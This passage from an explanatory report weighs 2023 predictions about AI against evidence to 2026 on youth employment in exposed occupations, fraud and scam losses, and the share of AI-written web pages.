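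Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, gives interest rates a somewhat larger role, estimating from US Census Bureau records that they could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment by mid-2025. Tucker also finds the main pattern in these records. In the most exposed combinations of industry and state, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. Hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT came out, which is puzzling because few firms could have reorganised any work around it by then.

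Companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, especially in technology, and may have been correcting that mistake. Youth employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. A return to normal would explain the first 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17, which took employment well below its starting level relative to the least exposed occupations.

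A change in American tax rules could have had a similar effect. From 2022, companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research and development, including software development, in the year they spent the money, which made programmers more expensive to employ. But the pattern barely changed when the team left out computer occupations, and the gap was only slightly smaller when they left out technology firms. So the tax change is a poor explanation for the whole gap, though it may have made matters worse for young programmers.

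Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, and adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 18 points to 9. The lower figure is better if something else has hurt young graduates, such as schooling lost during the pandemic, but it leaves out part of AI's effect if AI is replacing the knowledge people acquire at university. The data don't show which is the case. However, among occupations with few graduates, exposed jobs also declined relative to others, so education is unlikely to be the full explanation.

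The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, who are larger than the average employer. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths for young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points, within the margin of error, in a large national survey. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a difference of more than 20 points. They differ mainly on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of the discrepancy between the sources, but it would still be a mistake to apply the 19 per cent figure to the whole country.

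Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations in Denmark, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. This is the most awkward objection to the view that AI is taking young people's jobs, because one would expect hiring to fall most at the firms that use it.

AI could still reduce employment at firms that don't use it. A firm may lose work because its clients use AI, or its managers may hold back on hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. In 2023, Krishna announced a plan to slow hiring at IBM for jobs that AI had mostly not yet taken. In the United States, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 19 per cent in the states where people use Claude most, and by less in the states where they use it least. This suggests that AI contributed to the fall, although states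 that are quick to take up Claude probably differ from the others in many ways.

AI probably explains part of the gap. Interest rates or over-hiring alone can't easily explain the link with tasks that people hand over to a chatbot, the difference between age groups, or the continued widening of the gap. The size of AI's share is much less clear, and it could be under half.

### Translators, illustrators and other freelancers

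Payroll studies provide little information about some of the people who seemed most at risk in 2023, because many translators, illustrators and copywriters work for themselves and aren't on any company's payroll. If a magazine starts using AI to generate the drawings it used to commission, the illustrator loses income but no employer's headcount falls.

Eloundou and colleagues suggested that jobs might become more precarious before AI fully automated them, with staff writers becoming freelancers, for instance. Payroll records would show a writer leaving the staff but not any later loss of commissions.

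In the Brookings article, the Budget Lab also says that its measure could not detect job losses confined to narrow groups such as writers or translators, and that the effect on these groups was still very uncertain. A high exposure score is a reason to study translators first, but it is not evidence by itself that they have lost work. Their rate per word could fall while the number of working translators stayed the same, so a proper test would have to track their incomes as well as their numbers.

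### Graduates and layoffs in 2026

The payroll data to June 2026 still show no general loss of jobs. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had grown by about 4 per cent since November 2022, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample, which is a mild slowdown at most.

Unemployment among recent graduates is a poor measure of AI's effect, though it attracts more attention than these figures. Graduates suffer in any hiring slump because they are looking for a first job, while older workers already have one. Since 2022 American employers have hired and dismissed fewer workers in every age group, and that alone would leave more graduates without work. Equitable Growth, an American think tank, points out that many other things move the unemployment rate, so AI's effect on it is difficult to isolate.

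The unemployment rate can also miss the harm, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed. For both reasons, comparing young people in jobs more and less exposed to AI is more informative. The payroll team found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, so graduates entering the job market at a bad time doesn't fully explain it.

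There are good reasons to doubt employers who blame AI for layoffs. A chief executive who says that AI has made staff unnecessary sounds more impressive than one who admits to weak sales or too much hiring. A company that sells AI, as IBM does, is also advertising its product. Employers may also cite AI when software has not taken over the work, either because managers expect that it will or because the company needs the money for data centres.

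In an April 2023 article, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote that the company had gone from 700 people doing fairly manual human-resources work to fewer than 50 (Fortune, 2023). He called this a "shift" and said that AI freed employees for more valuable work, so some or all of them may have moved to other posts. The figures don't show how many people left the company, or whether IBM would have cut those posts anyway, so they can't be used to count layoffs caused by AI.

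Records of people leaving their jobs are a better guide, and they are mixed. A wave of AI layoffs would have increased departures among young workers in highly exposed occupations, but in the payroll data, departures fell at least as much there as in the least exposed occupations. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of California unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with college degrees. Company statements could even understate AI's effect, since employers can leave junior posts empty without announcing layoffs.

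### Mass job loss and harm to particular groups

Warnings in 2023 of mass unemployment within two or three years predicted far more harm than had occurred by the end of 2025. They may still prove early rather than wrong, but the evidence to mid-2026 does not support that conclusion, because total employment and employment in occupations exposed to AI were both still higher than when ChatGPT came out.

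Harm to particular groups is harder to judge. By the scoring date, one good set of payroll records showed a large jobs gap for young workers, and other American and Danish records showed a similar pattern. But a verdict of "borne out" also requires good evidence that AI caused the harm, and that is still missing. The strict verdict is therefore "cannot be scored", though the evidence leans towards the warning being right. The 2026 data strengthen that evidence because they rule out a brief correction after the pandemic as the explanation.

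The forecasters of 2023 mostly failed to predict which workers would be affected. Their rankings of occupations were useful, but age within an occupation turned out to matter at least as much. Krishna came closest to describing how the change would happen, because he spoke of not filling posts while most others spoke of AI replacing people. The harm from unfilled posts is easy to overlook because nobody is dismissed, and the people who lose out may never know that a job would have existed.

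### Did power move from workers to companies?

In their reply to the pause letter, Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed the idea that AI would end all jobs and worried instead about power shifting from workers to a few companies. They didn't say when this would happen or how to measure it. One possible measure is pay, since workers who lose bargaining power should eventually earn less than they otherwise would.

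So far, pay data show little effect from generative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries changed at similar rates in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. But base salary excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Employers also rarely cut salaries outright, so a loss of bargaining power could take years to affect salaries.

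The Danish survey gives the critics more support. In the workplaces that did most to promote chatbots, 19 per cent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Eighty-five per cent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks for their employer, and users' average pay did not change. If those reports are right, employers got more work for the same money. But workers may have overestimated the time they saved, and the extra work may have been worth little. The researchers couldn't check whether the firms had become more profitable, because the available financial records ended in 2022.

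Chatbot users were more likely than other workers to have changed occupation, often moving into better-paid work. The earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, but too few moved to raise average earnings. Chatbots may not have caused the moves, since more ambitious people may be quicker both to try new tools and to change jobs.

This evidence is not enough to judge the critics' forecast. Their examples were artists whose work companies had used without payment and the people who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT, and neither group appears in American payroll data or Danish wage records. For ordinary employees, the most useful test would be to track profits and wages at firms that adopted AI early. If output per worker rose at those firms for several years while pay stayed level with pay at other firms, the critics would have a strong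 case.

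## Did AI cause a surge in fraud and scams?

If AI was going to do widespread harm quickly, fraud was one of the most likely forms, because criminals can try a new tool right away, while companies can take years to reorganise their work around one.

### The forecasts of 2023

The Morung Express reported that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, told Congress in April 2023 that AI "could be used to turbocharge fraud and scams". Headlines around the world repeated the word "turbocharge", including DT Next's *AI tech like ChatGPT can be used to turbocharge fraud* (2023). The word suggests a large and sudden acceleration, but Khan said only that this could happen.

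The LLaMA leak had already prompted a bolder forecast of what Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology, described as an "explosion of misuse" that would include scams. A criminal with a private copy could write every target a different phishing message, asking for money or passwords in the name of someone the target trusted. People also worried that if an aide could fake Senator Blumenthal's voice for a hearing, a criminal could fake a grandchild's voice to beg for bail money.

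### Do scammers want everyone to believe them?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that scams would explode. They thought writing the emails was easy and that a spammer's main difficulty was probably finding the tiny fraction of people who would fall for a scam. They cited a well-known paper by Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, who argued that Nigerian scammers make their emails implausible on purpose. Sensible people delete such an email, so anyone who answers it is probably gullible enough to pay.

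The argument depends on the time that scammers spend on people who reply but never pay. Suppose a scammer sends a million emails, each reply takes five hours to deal with, and each victim pays $2,000. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Plausible email | Implausible email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who pay | 10 | 8 |
| Income | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Hours of work | 5,000 | 250 |
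| Income per hour | $4 | $64 |

The implausible email catches fewer people but pays 16 times as much per hour. If Herley was right, an LLM's fluent prose would be of little use to a scammer, and might even attract people who would never send money.

Jenna Burrell, who had spent years studying the subject through fieldwork, objected that Herley's paper relied on thought experiments that didn't match how people used the internet in Nigeria. Herley had assumed that scammers could easily collect money from another country and so had no practical need to mention Nigeria, but Burrell said moving money from abroad was hard for them. She also pointed out that the scammers' stories had become more plausible over time, whereas Herley's theory implied the opposite.

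Narayanan and Kapoor added her objections to their post and called them a "compelling reason" not to rely on Herley's arguments about scams from Nigeria. Her second objection is the more damaging because it compares the theory with what scammers did. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't withdraw their broader suggestion that finding victims is harder than writing to them, but they lost their main evidence for it.

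Even if Herley had been right about the past, his argument would have offered little reassurance about LLMs. In the example, the plausible email loses only because a person has to answer a thousand replies. If a chatbot answers them for almost nothing, the plausible email earns $4,000 more. Narayanan and Kapoor, who borrowed the argument, had already identified this weakness, since their exception for personalised conversation covered fraud as well as disinformation.

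### Reported losses from 2020 to 2025

In the United States, the FTC collects fraud reports from consumers, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints about all kinds of internet crime. Both agencies publish long-running figures. The table draws on the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) and *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025), and on the FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report*, *2024 IC3 Annual Report* and *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

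| Year | FTC: losses | FTC: fraud reports | FBI: losses | FBI: complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About $3 billion | 2.47 million | $4.2 billion | 792,000 |
| 2021 | Over $6 billion | 3.04 million | $6.9 billion | 847,000 |
| 2022 | $8.8 billion | 2.57 million | $10.3 billion | 801,000 |
| 2023 | Over $10 billion | 2.62 million | $12.5 billion | 880,000 |
| 2024 | $12.5 billion | 2.60 million | $16.6 billion | 860,000 |
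| 2025 | $15.9 billion | 3.0 million | $20.9 billion | 1,009,000 |

The FTC's 2020 figure follows from its statement that losses had risen by nearly 430 per cent by 2025. The two series aren't independent, because the FBI passes its complaints to the FTC's database. The FBI's totals also include crimes other than fraud, such as ransomware, though fraud made up about 85 per cent of the losses in 2025.

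Losses grew more slowly after ChatGPT came out than before, though they still roughly doubled. The FBI's total rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 43 per cent a year, and then by about 27 per cent a year over the next three years. The FTC's total nearly tripled in the two years to 2022, then less than doubled in the following three.

Slower growth doesn't prove that AI had no effect. The pandemic had pushed much of life online and cryptocurrency had boomed, so fraud might have levelled off after 2022 without some new help. How much of the rise needs explaining depends on how one extends the earlier trend:

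- If losses had kept rising by the same number of dollars a year as in 2020–22, the FBI's total would have reached $19.5 billion in 2025, which leaves $1.4 billion unexplained.
- If the line starts in 2019, the trend gives $17.1 billion and leaves $3.8 billion.
- If losses had kept growing at 43 per cent a year, they would have reached about $30 billion, far more than people actually reported.

None of these lines is obviously the right one, and even the unexplained billions could have causes other than AI.

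Britain is a useful comparison because criminals there could use the same AI tools. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, recorded about £1.3 billion in fraud losses in 2021 and just under £1.2 billion in 2024. Its figures cover fewer types of fraud than the American ones. British banks also refund many victims, which gives them a strong reason to stop suspicious payments. AI may well have helped criminals in Britain too, but not enough to outweigh whatever was holding losses down.

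### More victims or larger losses?

Losses reported to the FBI seem to have risen mainly because victims lost more each, rather than because there were more victims. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of complaints barely changed, but the average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to $12,900. From 2022 to 2025, complaints rose 26 per cent and the average loss rose 61 per cent, to $20,700. The FTC also attributes the long rise in its own figures largely to a sharp increase in the number of people who report losing $100,000 or more.

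The FTC's figures for 2024 look different. The number of reports was stable, but the share of people who said they had lost money jumped from 27 to 38 per cent in one year, according to the FTC. That is the pattern one would expect if AI had made scams more convincing, so it is worth checking which scams were responsible. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2022* (2023) gives the earlier shares for each type:

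| Type of report | Lost money, 2022 | Lost money, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor scams | 22% | 22% |
| Investment | 74% | 79% |
| Online shopping | 47% | 76% |
| Telephone and mobile services | 9% | 39% |
| Health care | 7% | 51% |

Cloned voices and polished messages should help most with impostor scams, in which the criminal poses as a relative, a company or an official, yet the share of people who lost money to these scams didn't change. The big jumps were in complaints about shopping, phone services and health care. It is hard to see why AI would make health-care scams seven times as successful without helping impostors. A change in who reports to the FTC, or in how it records those reports, seems more likely, though the FTC doesn't offer that explanation. The median loss also fell, from $650 to $497.

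Part of the rise in reports in 2025, from 2.6 million to 3 million, may come from collecting more of the reports that people were already making. The FTC added 70 data sources that year, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026).

Investment scams account for half the growth in the FBI's total since 2022. Losses to them rose from $3.3 billion to $8.6 billion, and most of that involved cryptocurrency. In the typical scheme, according to the FBI, a stranger makes contact by text, social media or a dating app, and moves the conversation to a messaging service. The victim then puts money into a fake trading platform, sees fake profits and invests more. Victims who try to withdraw their money are charged invented taxes and fees. Organised gangs in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, using trafficked people as forced labour.

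So the gangs behind the most expensive type of fraud in the country had a large workforce before they had good chatbots, and they could also reach victims easily. Losses to scams that began on social media were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher than in 2020* (2026), while losses of all kinds were a little over five times higher. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta let suspicious advertisers collect up to 32 automated "strikes" for financial fraud before it banned them. Gangs that can buy advertisements that easily have less need for AI to find victims.

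### The FBI's first count of AI complaints

In its report on 2025, the FBI counted complaints related to AI for the first time. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of all losses.

| Type of crime | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632 million | 7.3% |
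| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | 574 | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7 million | 0.9% |

(In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive, supplier or lawyer and redirect a payment.)

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related when the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", which is a very loose definition. It would include a man who lost his savings to a cloned voice, but also a man who sent money to a fake fund because it advertised an AI trading robot, even if the criminals never used AI. Investment scams make up 71 per cent of the AI-related losses, and such advertising is most common in those scams, so the overcount could be large. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the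 first time* (2026) told viewers that scammers had stolen this money "with the help of artificial intelligence", which the FBI's definition does not establish.

The figures also undercount AI-related fraud, since victims can't report AI they didn't notice. A well-written email could come from a person or a chatbot, and the recipient can't tell which. The FBI argues that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, citing the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses. But the gap would be the same if criminals had used no AI in the other cases.

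The harm that AI caused could therefore be more or less than $893 million. Thousands of people who lost money thought AI was involved, but the count began in 2025, so we can't tell from it whether that number was rising.

### Phishing and false invoices

Experiments leave little doubt that LLMs can write effective phishing emails. In 2023, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 112 people who had agreed to take part. Between 30 and 44 per cent of recipients clicked the link in emails GPT-4 wrote, compared with 69 to 79 per cent for emails people wrote using a set of rules for making messages convincing. Ordinary mass phishing emails got 19 to 28 per cent.

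In a second experiment with 101 people, which Heiding and colleagues published in 2024, AI tools searched for public information about each target and wrote a personal message without human help. Fifty-four per cent clicked, the same share as for messages by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. So AI had caught up with skilled people within about a year, and it was cheaper because an expert has to research every target by hand.

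To make money from a click, however, the criminal still has to get past spam filters, then obtain a password or persuade somebody to pay, and a bank may stop the payment. Tailored messages should have done the most damage in business email compromise, because the sums are large and the criminal has to sound like a particular colleague or supplier. American losses to this kind of fraud were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025, a rise of only 3 per cent in two years.

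Phishing complaints fell from about 300,000 in 2022 to 192,000 in 2025. This is weaker evidence of a decline in phishing than it seems, because the FBI files each complaint under a single type of crime. If a phishing email leads to a fake invoice, the case may appear only as business email compromise. People may also have stopped reporting phishing emails that they simply deleted. Losses filed under phishing rose from $19 million in 2023 to $216 million in 2025, but that was still only about 1 per cent of total reported losses.

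### Cloned voices

Scammers don't need AI to phone a grandparent and pretend to be a relative in trouble, and the FBI was warning about such calls as early as 2014. But a cloned voice removes one of the victim's best defences, noticing that the caller doesn't sound like the relative.

Reported losses to these scams are small. The FBI recorded 357 complaints about "emergency scams" in 2024, with losses of $2.7 million. For 2025, it reported losses of more than $5 million to "distress" scams. If the two categories cover the same scams, losses nearly doubled in a year, but they were still only about one dollar in every 4,000 that people reported losing to internet crime. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau. Even if victims of these scams report them at that rate, the full loss would be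 only about $100 million.

Elderly victims may be too ashamed to tell anyone, and some never learn that the caller was a stranger. But there is little sign of an unreported surge in the wider category of impostor scams either. According to the FTC, reported losses to impostors rose about 31 per cent, from $2.7 billion in 2022 to $3.5 billion in 2025, while losses to all fraud rose about 80 per cent.

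Impersonation of government officials is an exception. Losses and complaints both nearly doubled in 2025, with losses reaching $798 million. Only 260 of the 32,424 complaints mentioned AI, though someone who mistook an AI clone of an official for the real person would have had no reason to mention it.

### The Arup video call

In early 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup received a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The worker was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fakes. The worker made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million (US$25 million).

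The case became the standard example of deepfake fraud, and for good reason. A careful employee might use a video call to check a suspicious email, and here the call itself was faked. But Hong Kong police believed the criminals had prepared the footage in advance from existing videos, so the fakes may not have been able to hold a conversation. An unexpected question or a call to the real chief financial officer on a known number might have exposed them.

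The Arup case is also very unusual. The 135 American complaints about business email compromise that mentioned AI in 2025 involved losses totaling $30 million, not much more than Arup alone lost. Companies may hide such losses to protect their reputations, though a listed company would find it hard to hide many losses as large as Arup's.

Job applicants have also used faked video in interviews. The FBI describes some whose lips didn't match their words, or who coughed without visibly moving. In reports that mentioned AI, victims reported losing about $13 million to employment scams of all kinds, but that figure is a poor measure of the damage because the applicants using faked video usually wanted to get into a company's computer network.

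### Translation and long conversations

Good translation should let scammers reach more people. A gang whose workers speak little English can use an LLM to write to Americans in natural English, or to people in Finland or Japan, whose languages few foreign criminals know. Loss figures don't show how often this happens, because a well-translated message looks like any other. A better test would be whether fraud from abroad grew faster after 2022 in countries with less widely spoken languages than in English-speaking countries, where many foreign scammers already knew the language.

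Criminals have the most money to gain from using AI in long conversations. Investment and romance scams cost Americans $9.6 billion in 2025, nearly half of all losses reported to the FBI, and both depend on winning someone's trust over weeks or months. The FBI reports that investment scammers often use AI to quickly generate thousands of unique conversations. In the basic income experiment described earlier, one sustained conversation with a chatbot persuaded people far more than passing remarks did.

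But human scammers were already very good at this. In 2024 the FBI contacted 4,323 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 76 per cent of them didn't know they were being scammed. It would be hard for a chatbot to do much better. Chatbots probably help gangs more by letting each worker keep up many more conversations at once. If so, gangs should be stealing more with the same number of workers, or the same amount with fewer. Victims' complaints don't show how many workers a gang uses, but records from police raids on scam compounds could.

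### Estimates of $40 billion and $148 billion

The largest figures in public debate are estimates scaled up from reported losses. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises one by the Consumer Federation of America, which puts the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud.

The first figure is 7.1 times the FBI's total. Multiplying the FBI's $893 million by 7.1 gives $6.3 billion, so the group appears to have used the same multiplier for AI. The resulting estimate has every weakness of the FBI's loose definition and also assumes that victims who mention AI are as likely to report as everyone else. The summary also calls the $6.3 billion "another" loss, but the FBI's total already includes its AI complaints.

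Estimates of the ratio of actual to reported fraud losses vary enormously. The FTC estimated that fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, nearly 16 times the losses they reported to it. Most victims don't report fraud, so the true cost is surely much higher than the official totals, but nobody knows it well enough to work out a trend, let alone AI's part in one.

Deloitte, a consulting firm, forecast in 2024 that generative AI could enable fraud losses in the United States to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure is close to the $12.5 billion the FBI reported for all internet crime that year, and AI can have accounted for only part of those losses, though many people have quoted the forecast as one of AI fraud. If the FBI's total keeps growing as it did from 2023 to 2025, it will reach about $35 billion in 2027. Deloitte could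 therefore be nearly right about the total even if AI contributed very little.

Companies that sell fraud detection often publish percentage increases, which are even weaker evidence. A firm that caught two deepfakes one year and 62 the next can advertise a rise of 3,000 per cent. The number may have risen because the firm's customers changed or its software got better at finding fakes. The percentage would be useful only if the firm also published how many fakes it found, how many checks it made and how much money its customers lost.

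### More fraud, and an unknown share for AI

Predictions made in 2023 that Americans would report much more fraud by the end of 2025 were correct, but extending the existing trend would have given the same answer. The explosion of scams that some feared would soon follow the LLaMA leak did not happen. Growth in the FBI's total slowed from 49 per cent in 2022 to 22 per cent in 2023. It rose to 33 per cent in 2024, still below the rates of 2021 and 2022.

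Khan's warning can't be judged right or wrong because she said only what could happen. The stronger claim that AI would cause a large part of the rise in fraud can't be settled either, because nobody has traced more than a small part of the losses to AI. For the period up to 2025, the evidence leans against that claim. Business email compromise and impostor scams, where AI should have helped scammers most, grew more slowly than fraud as a whole. Investment scams are the main reason to doubt this conclusion, because they added more dollars to the total than any other type and AI could be conducting much of the conversation without the victims knowing.

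The sceptics' record is not much better. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that cheap AI-generated text wouldn't be enough to set off an immediate wave of fraud, but their first explanation rested on a paper they soon had to stop relying on. It is still unclear whether they were right to make an exception for personalised conversation, which concerns the scams that cost people the most.

The figures for 2026 aren't out yet, because both agencies publish each year's totals the following spring. The FBI's second count of AI complaints could be double the first even if criminals use AI no more than before, because more people will mention AI in their complaints as they hear about AI scams. Investigators could avoid this problem by examining a random sample of cases each year, checking the messages, recordings and seized computers for signs of AI whether or not the victim suspected it.

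## Did machine-made content flood the web and the inbox?

The last warning was that machine-written text would fill the web and people's inboxes until it was hard to find anything else. The volume part is fairly easy to check, because researchers can draw a random sample of web pages and test each one for signs of AI. This evidence is better than fraud statistics, which depend on victims noticing a crime and reporting it.

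### Where the 90 per cent figure came from

The most repeated forecast was that 90 per cent of online content would be synthetic by 2026. Many people took it from *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency. Europol had written that "as much as 90% of online content may be synthetically generated by 2026". It attributed this to "experts" but gave no sample, method or calculation, and cited only Nina Schick's book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*. The book came out in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so the estimate can't have been based on ChatGPT's spread.

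The claim grew firmer as people repeated it. Harrison, in *Experts*, quoted Europol's cautious sentence, but the headline said that 90 per cent of online content "Will Be AI-Generated by 2026". In July, Kahlert (2023), in *Less is more, but it's already all 'too much'*, called it the prediction of a "new" Europol report that was in fact more than a year old. The following month Sevilla (2023), in *Navigating the AI content boom*, attributed it to "a study by Europol", although Europol had only cited one book for it in a footnote.

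Europol's definition of synthetic media is also much broader than most readers would assume. It covers any media generated or manipulated with AI, so a holiday photo that a phone automatically sharpened could qualify. Europol thought people made most synthetic media for games or to improve services, so most of it would not be junk.

Europol's sentence includes both "as much as" and "may", so it can't be judged right or wrong. Now that 2026 is nearly over, we can check the headline, at least for text.

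### Stack Overflow and the first signs

Gary Marcus made a bolder forecast in December 2022, writing in *AI's Jurassic Park moment* that society was "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation". He said the first of it had already reached Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The site had temporarily banned answers from ChatGPT because users were posting so many and too many were wrong. Marcus warned that if worthless code filled the site, programmers would leave and it would die. He also expected scam artists to build whole rings of fake websites to sell advertising.

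Narayanan and Kapoor interpreted the same early signs differently in their LLaMA post in AI as Normal Technology. They classed the chatbot answers, the science-fiction magazine's bot-written submissions and search-engine spam as "non-malicious misuse" by people who only wanted to save time or make money. That kind of misuse had clearly begun, regardless of what happened later with propaganda and scams.

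The two accounts differ on what kind of content would flood the web. If AI filled it with dull advertising copy, Marcus would be right about the amount but wrong about the kind.

### How a detector can mislead

Nearly all measurements of AI-made text rely on detectors, programs that use word choice and sentence structure to estimate whether AI wrote a passage. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, and these false flags matter more than people expect.

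Suppose AI made 100 of 1,000 pages, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the human pages. These numbers are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made pages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Human-written pages | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All pages | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 135 of the 1,000 pages, although AI made only 100, and 90 of those flags (two-thirds) are right. If AI had made only 10 of the pages, the same detector would flag about 58, and about 15 per cent of those flags would be right.

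Someone who knows both error rates can correct the total:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false-flag rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-flag rate}} = \frac{0.135 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.10$$

The correction gives the right total but doesn't identify the 45 authors the detector wrongly flagged, so detectors are much better for estimating trends than for judging individuals. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from October 2026, when the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and a flag alone couldn't show whether that was true.

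Researchers measure how often detectors mistake human writing for AI writing by running them on pages from before ChatGPT, when almost every flag must be a mistake. Visokay and colleagues' main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of English pages from before 2022, but 28.5 per cent of pages that mixed English with another language. In one standard test, it correctly identified 72 per cent of the AI-written texts in English but only 36 per cent of those in other languages.

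Short texts are even harder to classify. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called Binoculars on passages of ten words or fewer. It caught 62 per cent of the AI-written passages but also flagged 35 per cent of the human ones as AI-written. Figures for the share of AI-written comments or one-line product reviews therefore deserve little trust.

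### How much of the web is AI-made?

AI's share of all web pages rises much more slowly than its share of the pages published each month, because the web still holds a huge number of pages from before 2022.

The best evidence on new pages before the scoring date comes from Dolezal and colleagues, who sampled English-language websites that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They took the longest paragraph of each page, left out any under 100 words, and ran the rest through Pangram v3, a commercial AI detector that had done best in their own tests. By the first half of 2025, AI had written or helped write about 35 per cent of new sites. Pangram's maker paid for the team's use of the detector through a research grant, but the team applied for the grant only after choosing Pangram.

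Two teams have tested both old and new pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies much of the open web. Visokay and colleagues tested 5.1 million pages in every language and corrected the results for detector errors. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 490,000 English pages for the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* and reported the share that the detector flagged.

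| What the team sampled | Detector | Date | AI-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| New English-language sites (Dolezal and colleagues) | Pangram v3 | First half of 2025 | About 35% |
| All pages, every language (Visokay and colleagues) | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected | August 2026 | About 24% |
| All pages in English only (Visokay and colleagues) | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected | August 2026 | 33% |
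| All English pages (Bestvater and colleagues) | Open Pangram, uncorrected | July 2026 | 10% |

The last two rows both describe English pages in the same archive in the same summer, but one figure is three times the other. Pew seems to have used a stricter setting, because its detector flagged only about 1 per cent of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT. A strict setting wrongly flags fewer human-written pages but misses more text that AI only edited, and Pew didn't adjust its figure for what it missed. Visokay and colleagues did adjust theirs, and they also left out pages with very little text. These differences probably explain much of the gap, but it is still too wide to treat either number as exact. A fair summary is that AI had written or edited between a tenth and a third of English pages by mid-2026.

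Pew's figure is closer to the others for pages published since ChatGPT's release, of which the detector flagged over a third. But only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date in their code, according to the Pew Research Center's notes on its method, and those pages may not be typical.

Changes in word use and punctuation provide evidence that doesn't depend on detectors. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes, which chatbots overuse, were about twice as common on recent pages in 2026 as in 2023, and that words such as "delve" and "tapestry" were more than twice as common. People may have picked up some of these habits from chatbots, but such a large, fast change fits the detectors' results.

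Visokay and colleagues estimate that growth in AI's share of all web pages sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year after that. Counting back from August 2026 at the later rate gives a share of about 19 per cent at the scoring date. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported that the search-marketing firm Graphite had analysed 65,000 articles and found that AI and human writers were producing roughly equal numbers of new ones. Graphite later found that AI's share of new articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. Even so, AI's share of all pages keeps rising as long as new pages contain more AI text than the old ones they join or replace.

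AI text is far less common where somebody checks what gets published. Visokay and colleagues put it at 30 per cent of .com pages in August 2026 but only about 6 per cent of American government and university pages. They also cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which found signs of AI in roughly 9 per cent, mostly at small local papers. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) cites estimates of about 40 per cent for news contributions on Medium and Quora, where anyone can post, and just over 5 per cent for new English Wikipedia articles, which volunteer editors patrol.

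### Half the uploads and a sliver of the listening

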